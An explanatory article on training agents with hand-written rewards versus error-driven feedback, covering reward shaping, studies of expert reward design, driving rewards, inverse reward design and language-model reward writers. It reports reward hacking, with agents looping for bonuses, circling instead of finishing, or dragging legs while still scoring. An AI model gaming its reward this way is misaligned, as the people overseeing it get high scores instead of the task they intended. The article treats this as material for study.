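# Error-driven learning and hand-specified reward in training agents for open-ended tasks

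## What a reward, an error and an open-ended task are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, that scores the results. The program is called the agent, and the environment is everything it acts on. In the classic arrangement, people write the scoring rule, or reward function, before training starts, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Error-driven learning is a looser term for methods in which a discrepancy or failure determines each change to the learner. Examples include a wrong prediction, a program that crashes, or a driving instructor grabbing the wheel.

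Most agents that train on a hand-written reward also learn from errors internally, so the two approaches overlap more than their names suggest. Learning from errors can seem an attractive alternative to writing a reward when nobody can fully specify what counts as success at a task.

### Reward, return and value

A robot must find its charging dock in a corridor of numbered squares. At each step, the robot is in some state (the square it occupies) and chooses an action (forward or back). It then receives a new state and a reward from the environment. If the designers set the reward to 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other step, the reward is sparse, because it arrives only at success. A dense reward would give feedback at most steps, such as a bonus for each square of progress. A reward is fully specified when people write out the reward function before training and intend it to cover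 every situation the agent will meet.

The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network. An attempt, or rollout, is one complete try at the task.

Training aims at the total reward over time, which usually takes the form of a discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after the one that follows, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a robot four squares from the dock that drives straight there collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A robot that wanders and arrives on the tenth step gets a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. Discounting therefore favors the faster robot, even though the reward function has no term for time.

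The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state onward if the agent keeps to its current policy. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience, using errors to correct its estimates.

### How a reward-trained agent learns from errors

The simplest error-driven rule is the delta rule. A predictor multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products to get an output. After each example the rule adjusts every weight:

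change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

If the output is below the target, the weights on the active inputs increase. A weight stays the same if its input or the error is zero.

Widrow and Hoff published the rule as an engineering method in 1960. In 1972 the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner proposed essentially the same rule to explain an odd result in animal learning called blocking. Experimenters first taught a rabbit that a tone precedes a puff of air to the eye, then presented the tone and a light together before the same puff. When they later showed the light alone, the rabbit responded little or not at all. The delta rule reproduces this result. Because the tone already predicted the puff, the error was close to zero and the weight on the light barely changed, even though the light and the puff had occurred together many times.

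In the corridor nobody supplies the robot with a correct target for V(s). Temporal-difference learning, a family of methods at the centre of reinforcement learning, builds a target from the very next step. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state the agent lands in. Say the robot's current estimate for its square is V(s) = 0.5. It drives forward, receives r = 0, and arrives in a square with V(s′) = 0.8. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves V(s) from 0.5 to 0.522. No reward arrived on this step. The robot learned anyway, because the new square turned out better than the old estimate implied. If V(s′) stayed at 0.8, ten such updates would carry V(s) to about 0.643, on its way to 0.72.

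This is the delta rule with an estimated target. Barto and Dietterich note in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* that temporal-difference methods can be viewed as supervised learning, in which a teacher provides correct answers, with two differences. The learner computes its targets from its own estimates of future states, and the states it trains on depend on its current policy, so the training data shift as the agent changes.

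An agent can also wait until the attempt is over and use the actual return G as the target. If the value estimates stay fixed during the attempt, the resulting error, G − V(s), equals the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors from s to the end.

Prediction errors also change the policy. The update depends on the advantage, which is how much better an action or attempt did than expected. In a simple version, the agent keeps a numerical preference for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities. Suppose two actions are equally likely, the average reward so far is 0.4, and the agent tries one action and receives 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the preference for that action rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.03, and the preference for the other falls by the same amount. If the reward had been 0.4, neither preference would have changed. Subtracting the average doesn't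 change the expected direction of the update, but it reduces the noise and therefore the time that learning takes.

So even an agent with a fully specified reward learns from error in each update. It is therefore better to ask where the criterion of success comes from, when somebody sets it, and how much the learner can learn from each failure than to ask whether the agent learns from reward or from error.

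### Three meanings of "error-driven"

Writers use the term for at least three different things.

The narrowest meaning is prediction error inside the learner, as in the delta rule and δ. An error of this kind is only a gap between an output and a target, and the target decides what the agent ends up learning. In the corridor the target includes r, so the designers' reward function is still the criterion, however many errors the robot makes on the way. (Some methods do away with the external reward and pay the agent for prediction error itself, which is a different use of the same quantity.)

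People also call learning error-driven when an agent tries, fails, and receives a score for the outcome. Barto and Dietterich illustrate why such failures are worth having with a car that learns to steer. One could record a skilled driver and train a program to copy the driver's action in each position on the road. The recordings contain only positions that a good driver gets into. Sooner or later the program errs, the right-hand wheels leave the road, and the car is in a state that never occurred in training. Even a program that is 99.99% correct on the recorded positions can crash from there. A reinforcement learner drives itself, so it visits the bad positions, collects a large negative reward for the crash, and learns to stay clear of the road's edge. (An early self-driving project, ALVINN, tackled the same gap from the other side, by generating artificial examples of a car far off course.)

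In the richest sense of "error", the failure comes with an explanation or a correction. When an agent writes software, a unit test (a short program that checks another program's behaviour) may return only "fail". An error message can add that line 40 divides by zero, and a reviewer can supply a corrected line.

The same event can be an error in all three senses. When an agent's program fails its test, the value estimate was too high, the attempt scores zero, and the error message shows which line is faulty. Training methods differ in which of these they use, and a method that uses only the score loses the information in the message.

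### Evaluative and instructive feedback

In reinforcement learning, a score is usually called evaluative feedback and a correction is called instructive feedback. Evaluative feedback indicates how good the chosen action was, but not whether a better action existed or which one it was. In its pure form, it depends entirely on the action taken. Purely instructive feedback indicates the correct action, regardless of what the learner did.

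Barto and Dietterich illustrate evaluative feedback with a person looking for mobile phone reception. The signal indicator shows the strength at the current spot but not which way to walk, so the person has to move about, compare readings and remember the good places. Instructive feedback would be a list of the best spots. They add that "best" is relative, so a learner with only scores must try inferior options to know that they are inferior. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory can stop at the first match, because the match is recognisable on its own.

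The number of tries this search takes depends on the number of options. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 possible edits repairs a program. An agent that receives only pass or fail, and has no other clue, will need about 500 tries on average. It will need only one if a correction names the edit, and between five and six on average if an error message narrows the options to ten.

Error messages and critiques fall between purely evaluative and purely instructive feedback. Like a score, they depend on what the agent did, but they also give some information about what was wrong. It is reasonable to call them instructive in a broad sense, since they narrow the search for a better action.

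Barto and Dietterich observe that a supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by giving more reward for smaller errors, though this makes the problem harder for no gain. The reverse conversion is generally impossible because the learner cannot recover the correction from the score.

People often settle for scores because no one has the corrections. People can read handwriting easily but cannot explain how they do it, so they can supply examples of right answers but no exact specification. Few people or none can demonstrate the right behaviour in master-level chess or the control of a national power grid, but people can still judge an attempt. Rich feedback has to come from a source with more information than whether the attempt succeeded, and it still needs a criterion. A division-by-zero message reflects the rules of arithmetic and of the programming language, and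 a program that runs without any message may still do something its user never wanted.

### Two senses of "open-ended"

In everyday use, an open-ended task is one with many acceptable outcomes and no complete test of success. Examples include writing a briefing, tidying a flat and building an app from a vague request. People can usually recognise a good result and can often say what is wrong with a bad one, but they don't have a list of conditions that separates every good result from every bad one.

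Researchers who study lifelong learning in robots use "open-ended" in a different sense, to describe an endless series of tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning*, Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that must solve such a series when the tasks are not known in advance, so its designers cannot specify the relevant states, actions and rewards when they build it. They propose that the agent construct its own description of each task as the task arrives, guided by the rewards it observes.

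Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found that definition not entirely satisfactory, although several people, including Sigaud, worked on both papers. One of their objections is that if nobody can anticipate the tasks, the designers cannot provide the matching reward functions in advance. That seems right, but somebody could still score each task when it comes up, which is roughly what the earlier framework assumes. The work of specifying success would then never finish.

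Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness more simply. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process produces something new to that observer. This can be a goal, a reward function, an environment or a behaviour. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things. In the version they develop furthest, an agent faces an open-ended problem when its goals come from such a process. The reward function then takes the goal as an extra input, so the same behaviour can score well for one goal and badly for another.

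The definition includes some dull cases, as Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge, such as counting to ever larger numbers or driving at speeds that approach a maximum without reaching it. They suggest having the observer accept only substantial novelty, or requiring that new kinds of goal keep appearing as well as new goals of one kind. Neither change yields a sharp boundary. Real agents also have finite lives, so a long enough finite list of goals may look endless to an agent that will never get through it.

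Work can be open-ended in one sense but not the other. A game that keeps generating new levels, each with a clear winning condition, is an endless series of tasks that are individually easy to score. A single essay is only one task, but it has no complete test. Designers writing a reward by hand cannot fully specify the criterion for the essay, while for the game they cannot list every task. A household robot that takes requests for years would present both problems.

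### Four questions for comparing training signals

Difficulty of specification is the amount that people must know, write down or do before the training signal exists. The task metric is the measure of success that the designers care about, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in that serves as the training signal. For the robot, the two are nearly the same because docking is easy to detect. For a briefing, the metric might be whether it helped its reader decide well, and any signal available during training will be a proxy. People do the work of specifying a reward function up front, but they must keep supplying corrections for as long as training lasts.

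A signal is brittle if a small flaw in it causes a large failure. Suppose the robot's designers add a bonus b for each square of progress towards the dock but forget to deduct anything for moving away. On the last square before the dock, docking yields 1 + b, while shuttling back and forth for ever yields 0.9b/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74b. With b = 0.25, docking yields more (1.25 against 1.18), so the oversight doesn't matter. With b = 0.3, shuttling yields more (1.42 against 1.30), and the ideal policy for this reward never docks.

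Robustness is whether performance holds when training conditions get harsher or change. One such condition is strong optimisation. A more capable agent, or one trained for longer, searches more thoroughly for ways to earn high reward, including reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way that does not achieve what the designers wanted. Another condition is noise in the feedback. Averaging over more attempts cancels out a checker's random mistakes if they are equally common in both directions, but it does not remove a consistent bias, such as overrating long answers, because the bias has become part of the target. The algorithm can change as well. If γ is set to 1 in the original corridor and the reward function stays the same, a robot that docks after 4,000 steps earns the same return as one that docks after four, because the pressure to hurry came from the discount.

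Generalisation is how far the learned behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution situations. A robot that always trained with the dock at the east end of a corridor may have learned to find docks, or it may have learned to drive east. Both policies earn full reward in training, and all their prediction errors shrink to zero. They would behave differently only in a corridor with the dock at the west end.

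## Writing a reward function by hand

The corridor robot's reward takes one line to write, with 1 for docking and 0 for everything else. The main advantage of such a sparse reward is that it can match the task metric exactly. Designers rarely use it alone, because learning from it can be impractically slow. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row between two options, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every return is 0. If the value estimates also start at 0, every prediction error is 0 too, and the policy doesn't change.

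Designers therefore add dense terms that reward signs of progress. Knox describes the usual loop in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Someone writes a candidate reward, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and watches what it does. If the behaviour is wrong, they change the reward and train again. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing and tuning the reward is often the main difficulty in humanoid walking.

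The standard textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome and let the agent work out how to achieve it. Knox agrees, and shows why with a robot that must reach a goal square as fast as possible. If the robot receives −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, its return is minus its travel time, so the fastest robot gets the highest return. If the designer instead gives it 1 for each step towards the goal, it can move back and forth to keep collecting the reward, as in the corridor. A reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step prevents this, but it hard-codes the designer's idea of the right direction, so the reward is wrong if the goal moves or the designer misread the map.

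### A bonus that backfires

A single misplaced bonus can cause the same shuttling. Suppose an agent stands on square A. The goal is one step to the left, and reaching it earns a reward of 5 and ends the attempt. Square B is one step to the right. The designers left in a bonus of 1 for every step from A to B because B mattered in an earlier version of the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Going straight to the goal earns 5. Stepping to B, back to A, to B again and so on collects the bonus every second step, which is worth

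1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The agent with the highest return therefore never reaches the goal. Looping for a while and then going to the goal returns less than looping forever. One round trip followed by the goal yields 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, and each further trip brings the total closer to 5.26. The result also depends on the discount. With γ = 0.8, the loop returns only 2.78, so the agent goes to the goal. With γ = 0.99, which a designer might well choose to make the agent more far-sighted, the loop returns about 50.

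This happened to Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account: they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. (Game-playing agents have found similar loops, such as the boat in CoastRunners that circled for points, which a later section covers with other exploits.)

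### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works a little like height on a hillside. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

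F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.9 in the example above, the step from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, but it comes one step later, so the discount reduces it to −0.9. The loop earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 however often the agent repeats it, so heading for the goal is the best choice again.

The same cancellation happens over any whole attempt. Every potential between the first state s₀ and the last state s_N is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, and the agent's behaviour cannot affect the second. Shaping therefore lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that this equal shift occurs under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays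 nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, may make the learned policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment than the theorem assumes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

A good potential is an estimate of each state's true value. If the estimate were perfect, the best achievable value in the shaped problem would be 0 everywhere, and the agent would only need to look one step ahead. One of the original test problems is a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. A natural potential for this grid is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left.

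The theorem guarantees only that shaping with a potential preserves the best policy for the original reward, whatever that policy is. If the designers forgot to penalise collisions, no choice of potential will add the missing penalty.

Potential-based shaping can also fail at the end of an attempt, because the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward for the last step is 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops, including at a time limit, fixes this.

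The theorem also doesn't make learning fast. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as starting the learner with value estimates taken from that potential. The potential is therefore a first guess, and a bad guess will mislead the agent until experience corrects it. Knox adds that users often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner stores a separate value for every state. An agent with a neural network and limited training may end up well short of the optimal policy, in which case the guarantee about optimal policies is of limited use.

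### What happens when experts do it

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The paper also studied how this practice affects the reward, using Hungry Thirsty, a toy grid world with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. Each attempt lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

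A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. In that order, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. (Not every metric fits this form, as the next section explains.) Designers can shape the reward by also rewarding the agent for not being thirsty, since drinking is a step towards eating. After discarding functions that obviously encoded the wrong task, the team had 5,196 candidates.

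They trained ten agents on each candidate reward function with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and ranked the candidates by how many fed steps the agents accumulated over training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the candidates again. The two rankings were barely related, which suggests that the quality of a reward function depends partly on the learning algorithm's settings. On Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the three comparisons between discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 gave 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11.

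The discount factor can have a large effect, as it did with the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1]. With a discount of 0.8, the team estimated from 1,000 repeat runs that the function averaged between 87,000 and 102,000 fed steps out of a possible 400,000. With a discount of 0.99, the range was 5,000 to 20,000.

Comparing algorithms took much more computing, so the team used only 107 reward functions, all written by people in the study described below. They trained agents with Q-learning and three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, none statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation between PPO and A2C was 0.25, and the plain task metric was the best function for both. Agents trained on one function, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], averaged 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

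These rankings count every step of training, so they reflect how fast an agent learns as well as how well it finally behaves. A reward function that came last might still have caught up later. But people add dense terms to speed up learning, and Booth and colleagues found that the speed-up depends on the combination of reward, algorithm and settings. They call a reward "overfit" if it does well only in the combination it was developed with, by analogy with a model that has memorised its training data. An overfit reward also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair if somebody tuned it for one of them.

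The same team then watched 30 people design rewards. All had used or studied reinforcement learning in some depth, and most were doctoral students, with seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and the people who trained the ten best agents received a small cash bonus. The first 12 struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the rest got a 4 × 4 one. Although any of the available algorithms could learn from the sparse metric, all but one participant shaped the reward.

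When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led an ideal planner to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The task was supposed to include every placement, so the other 53% failed to encode it. Distance matters because the agent can become thirsty on the way. On the smaller grid, an agent walking the nine steps between the farthest corners has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving without becoming thirsty, so it spends many more steps in the in-between states whose rewards the designer had chosen by intuition.

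Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and assigned numbers to match. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, and that being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, and submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The best policy for this reward is to drink forever, even though each number looks sensible on its own. The agent gets 0.3 per step for standing at the water and drinking, and risks −1 per step if it leaves and gets thirsty on the way. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of these warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for it, which failed when the corners were far apart.

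The team also reports that 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards, or 15 of the 22 who tried more than one function and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. An expert counted as overfitting if a function they had tried and dropped beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps on any of three standard algorithms. This definition is fairly broad, since the expert may never have used the algorithm on which the submitted reward did worse. Still, some of the gaps are very large. One participant dropped a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

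The evidence comes from one gridworld and an hour of work, and a professional with weeks to work would catch some of these mistakes. But the gridworld has only four numbers to set and a known metric to check them against, which makes it easier than most real tasks. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that states the task and one that designers can adjust to help the agent learn but don't use to report results.

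### Rewards for driving

Published reward functions for self-driving agents have the same problems, even though people spent months on the work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to earlier driving research and found "near-universal flaws".

The most telling check is whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would. For example, people would rather a car stay parked than drive well until it crashes halfway to its destination. But if a reward adds 1 for each stretch of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash, a car that completes four stretches and then crashes earns 3, while a parked car earns 0. Knox reports that seven of the nine published rewards that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher return. One of the rewards he lists, published with the CARLA driving simulator,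 gives progress along the route a weight of 1 and collision damage, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.000002.

A reward function has to get the sizes of rewards right as well as their order, because every trip carries some risk of a crash. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is correct, but a driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per trip, which is better than staying parked. Driving breaks even with parking at one crash in six trips. To move the break-even point to one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 100,000. Designers could set it that high, but some training code clips rewards to a narrow range, so a penalty of 100,000 may count no more than a penalty of 1.

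Of the 19 papers Knox reviewed, 13 also used shaping, rewarding behaviour such as keeping to the middle of the lane or staying far from other cars. He studied eight of these 13 closely. Only two acknowledged the shaping, and none separated the shaping terms from the true reward or used a recognised safe method, though Ng and colleagues had published one some two decades earlier. All eight research teams that described their design process to him had used trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still reported too little attention to the design phase, and noted the difficulty of combining goals that conflict and that change with the region, the weather and the type of road.

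A safe arrival usually earned more than a crash, so an agent that could drive safely had good reason to do so. The wrong ordering therefore doesn't mean that the trained cars preferred to crash. It matters when the agent can't drive safely yet or is in conditions where it should stay put, and those are the cases where a correct reward is most important.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

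If people get rewards wrong in predictable ways, one fix is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) do this in *Inverse Reward Design*, interpreting the reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

*Inverse Reward Design* describes a robot whose designer, Alice, expects it to encounter grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function doesn't account for lava, so a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive straight through it.

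The method starts from a model of Alice. She is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × U)

Here U is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward Alice wrote. The training environment had no lava, so her choice is equally likely whether the true reward penalises lava heavily or ignores it. The robot ends up with a wide range of possible values for lava and a narrow one for grass.

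The robot then plans cautiously, judging each route by the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose a shortcut over one square of lava saves four steps, each with a penalty of 0.1. The shortcut gains 0.4 if lava is harmless but loses 9.6 if lava carries a penalty of 10, so the robot goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in gridworlds with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Their robot ran into lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, heading for a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per square, and it still mostly avoided lava. All methods did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier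 was quite likely to label some lava square as a target.

Booth and colleagues note that their study of experts gives this repair some independent support. Many of their participants wrote rewards that were right in the easy layouts and wrong in the hard ones, which is the pattern the method assumes. But 17% wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, where the method would treat them as good evidence. The most common mistake, scoring each state without thinking about how scores accumulate, also led different people to err in the same direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled only a simple kind of designer error and left systematic mistakes to future work.

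Their method has practical limits too. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but also an unexpected pot of gold. The tested version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. If the robot perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no weighted sum that comes close to what Alice wants. The inference also has to solve planning problems explicitly, which is practical on a small grid but becomes a bottleneck in anything complicated. The researchers expected the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for asking the designer follow-up questions, but a robot that asks them still depends on human feedback.

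### Language models that write the reward

Another repair keeps the trial-and-error loop but has a language model run it. The best-known early system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and asked for a reward function in Python. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates. The system trained a policy on each, scored the policies on the task metric, and returned the best candidate to GPT-4 with a text summary of how the value of each term in the reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 revisions. Each run had five rounds of 16 candidates, so five independent runs produced 400 reward functions per task.

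The model gets the summary because a score alone does not show which term to fix. If a penalty has stayed near zero throughout training, for instance, the model can raise its weight or replace it. In the previous section's terms, the model that writes the reward gets rich feedback, while the robot still learns from numbers.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. That is 24 tasks, all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, and it includes draws with the human reward as well as wins. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which if anything put Eureka at a disadvantage. With an added curriculum of easier tasks, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

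Even so, Eureka could choose among hundreds of reward functions using the same metric on which the team then judged it, always with the same algorithm and settings. This is an efficient way to find a reward that suits one training set-up, but Booth and colleagues' results suggest that reward may not suit another. The need for a metric is a bigger restriction, because Eureka requires a program that can score any finished policy, and nobody has one ready for a task like "walk like a crab".

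Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) address that case in *ROOT*. A four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, yet still earn plenty of reward for moving forward. To catch this, their system films each trained policy, and a second model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) compares the video with the instruction. The system stores every reward it has tried in a tree, with the resulting policy, the measurements, the comments on the video and the lessons drawn. Three language-model roles then choose the next experiment: one proposes a change, one criticises it and one decides. They can return to an earlier reward if later edits made things worse.

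On three of the harder gaits, the full system averaged 51% on measures of correct leg coordination. It averaged 11% without the stored history, and 2% with neither the history nor the video feedback. The team did not test a version with history but no video, so it is unclear how much the video contributes to the full system.

ROOT's results against other reward-writing systems are more mixed. Three models that had taken no part in the search rated how well the behaviour matched the instruction, giving ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the best rival 3.56. On measured coordination, ROOT led at trotting with 86.8% to Eureka's 79.6%, roughly tied for first place at cantering, and came second at the crab and spider walks. It scored 48% at the crab walk, against 65% for Text2Reward. Human viewers compared pairs of videos for three gaits and preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the comparisons in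 which they had a preference, though the low end of that range is close to chance. The trotting policy kept its diagonal gait on a physical robot without further training.

People still supply much of the information these methods need. For Eureka, they wrote the task description, the simulator and the metric. ROOT picks its final policy without a formula for success, but someone has to describe the gait and tell the model what the robot can sense. The description of the canter specifies which legs should land together and in what order. In one of the two simulators, the instructions also give the model a fair amount of a locomotion engineer's knowledge by requiring it to include terms for body orientation, body height, how long the feet spend in the air, the timing of foot contacts and sideways foot spacing.

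Hand-written measurements are also still the check on the models' judgement. The panel gave one rival system 3.94 out of 5 for its trot, but the same policy scored 0% on the contact-based measure, which combines survival, speed, coordination and smoothness.

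## Limits on what a reward can state in advance

A designer who forgot about lava could, in principle, add it to the reward function later. For some other goals, no reward function of the usual kind can express what the designer wants. Far more often, a suitable function may well exist, but nobody knows how to write it. A proof can settle whether a reward function exists, but we can only learn how hard it is to write one from people's attempts.

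### Tasks that no reward expresses

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a reward can express any goal. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice writes a reward for a task she has in mind, and Bob, a learning agent, maximises it. She can describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. Her reward must be Markov, which means it can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of description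 there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

In a small example, Bob alternates between states 1 and 2 whatever he does, and in each state he chooses action 1 or action 2. Alice wants him to take the same action in both states and doesn't mind which. So the policies (1, 1) and (2, 2) are acceptable, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) are not.

Let r₂(1) be the reward for action 1 in state 2, and r₂(2) the reward for action 2 there. Bob's actions don't affect where he goes, so the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards it earns in each state. The policies (1, 1) and (1, 2) earn the same reward in state 1, so (1, 1) has a higher value than (1, 2) only if r₂(1) > r₂(2). Likewise, (2, 2) has a higher value than (2, 1) only if r₂(2) > r₂(1), and no choice of rewards satisfies both conditions.

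Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which Bob must take different actions in the two states. They also mention a grid world where the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. Alice could easily reward (1, 1) alone, but that would rule out a solution she was happy with. A request for consistent headings in a document, in any style, has this form.

Sometimes it helps to require only that acceptable policies rank above unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable policies aren't ranked equally. If Alice wants action 1 in at least one state, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 ranks all three acceptable policies above (2, 2). It also ranks (1, 1) the highest of the three, although she had no such preference. Any reward that made all three equally good would make (2, 2) just as good.

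Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real tasks have this problem.

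"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and the task, which is more than most designers have. Even then, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The designer may therefore need to know which environment the agent will work in before writing a reward.

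### Adding memory

The contradiction disappears if the state includes Bob's previous action. Alice can then give a reward of 1 whenever he repeats it and 0 whenever he switches. Both acceptable policies receive the full reward from the second step onwards, and the other two receive nothing.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out in general when such a repair is necessary. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and between gambles over histories. They begin with four classical conditions on rational preference:

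- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions can be summarised by a utility u for each history. A reward then follows immediately, because each step can pay the amount by which it raises the utility:

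reward for a step = u(history with the step added) − u(history so far)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, but computing them may require remembering everything that has happened.

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If one continuation is better than another by some amount, putting the same first step in front of both must multiply that amount by a discount between 0 and 1. The first step can shrink or close the gap but never reverse it. Bob's task breaks this rule because action 1 in state 2 is the better choice if he took action 1 in state 1, but the worse choice if he took action 2 there. Together, the five conditions are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to match the preferences.

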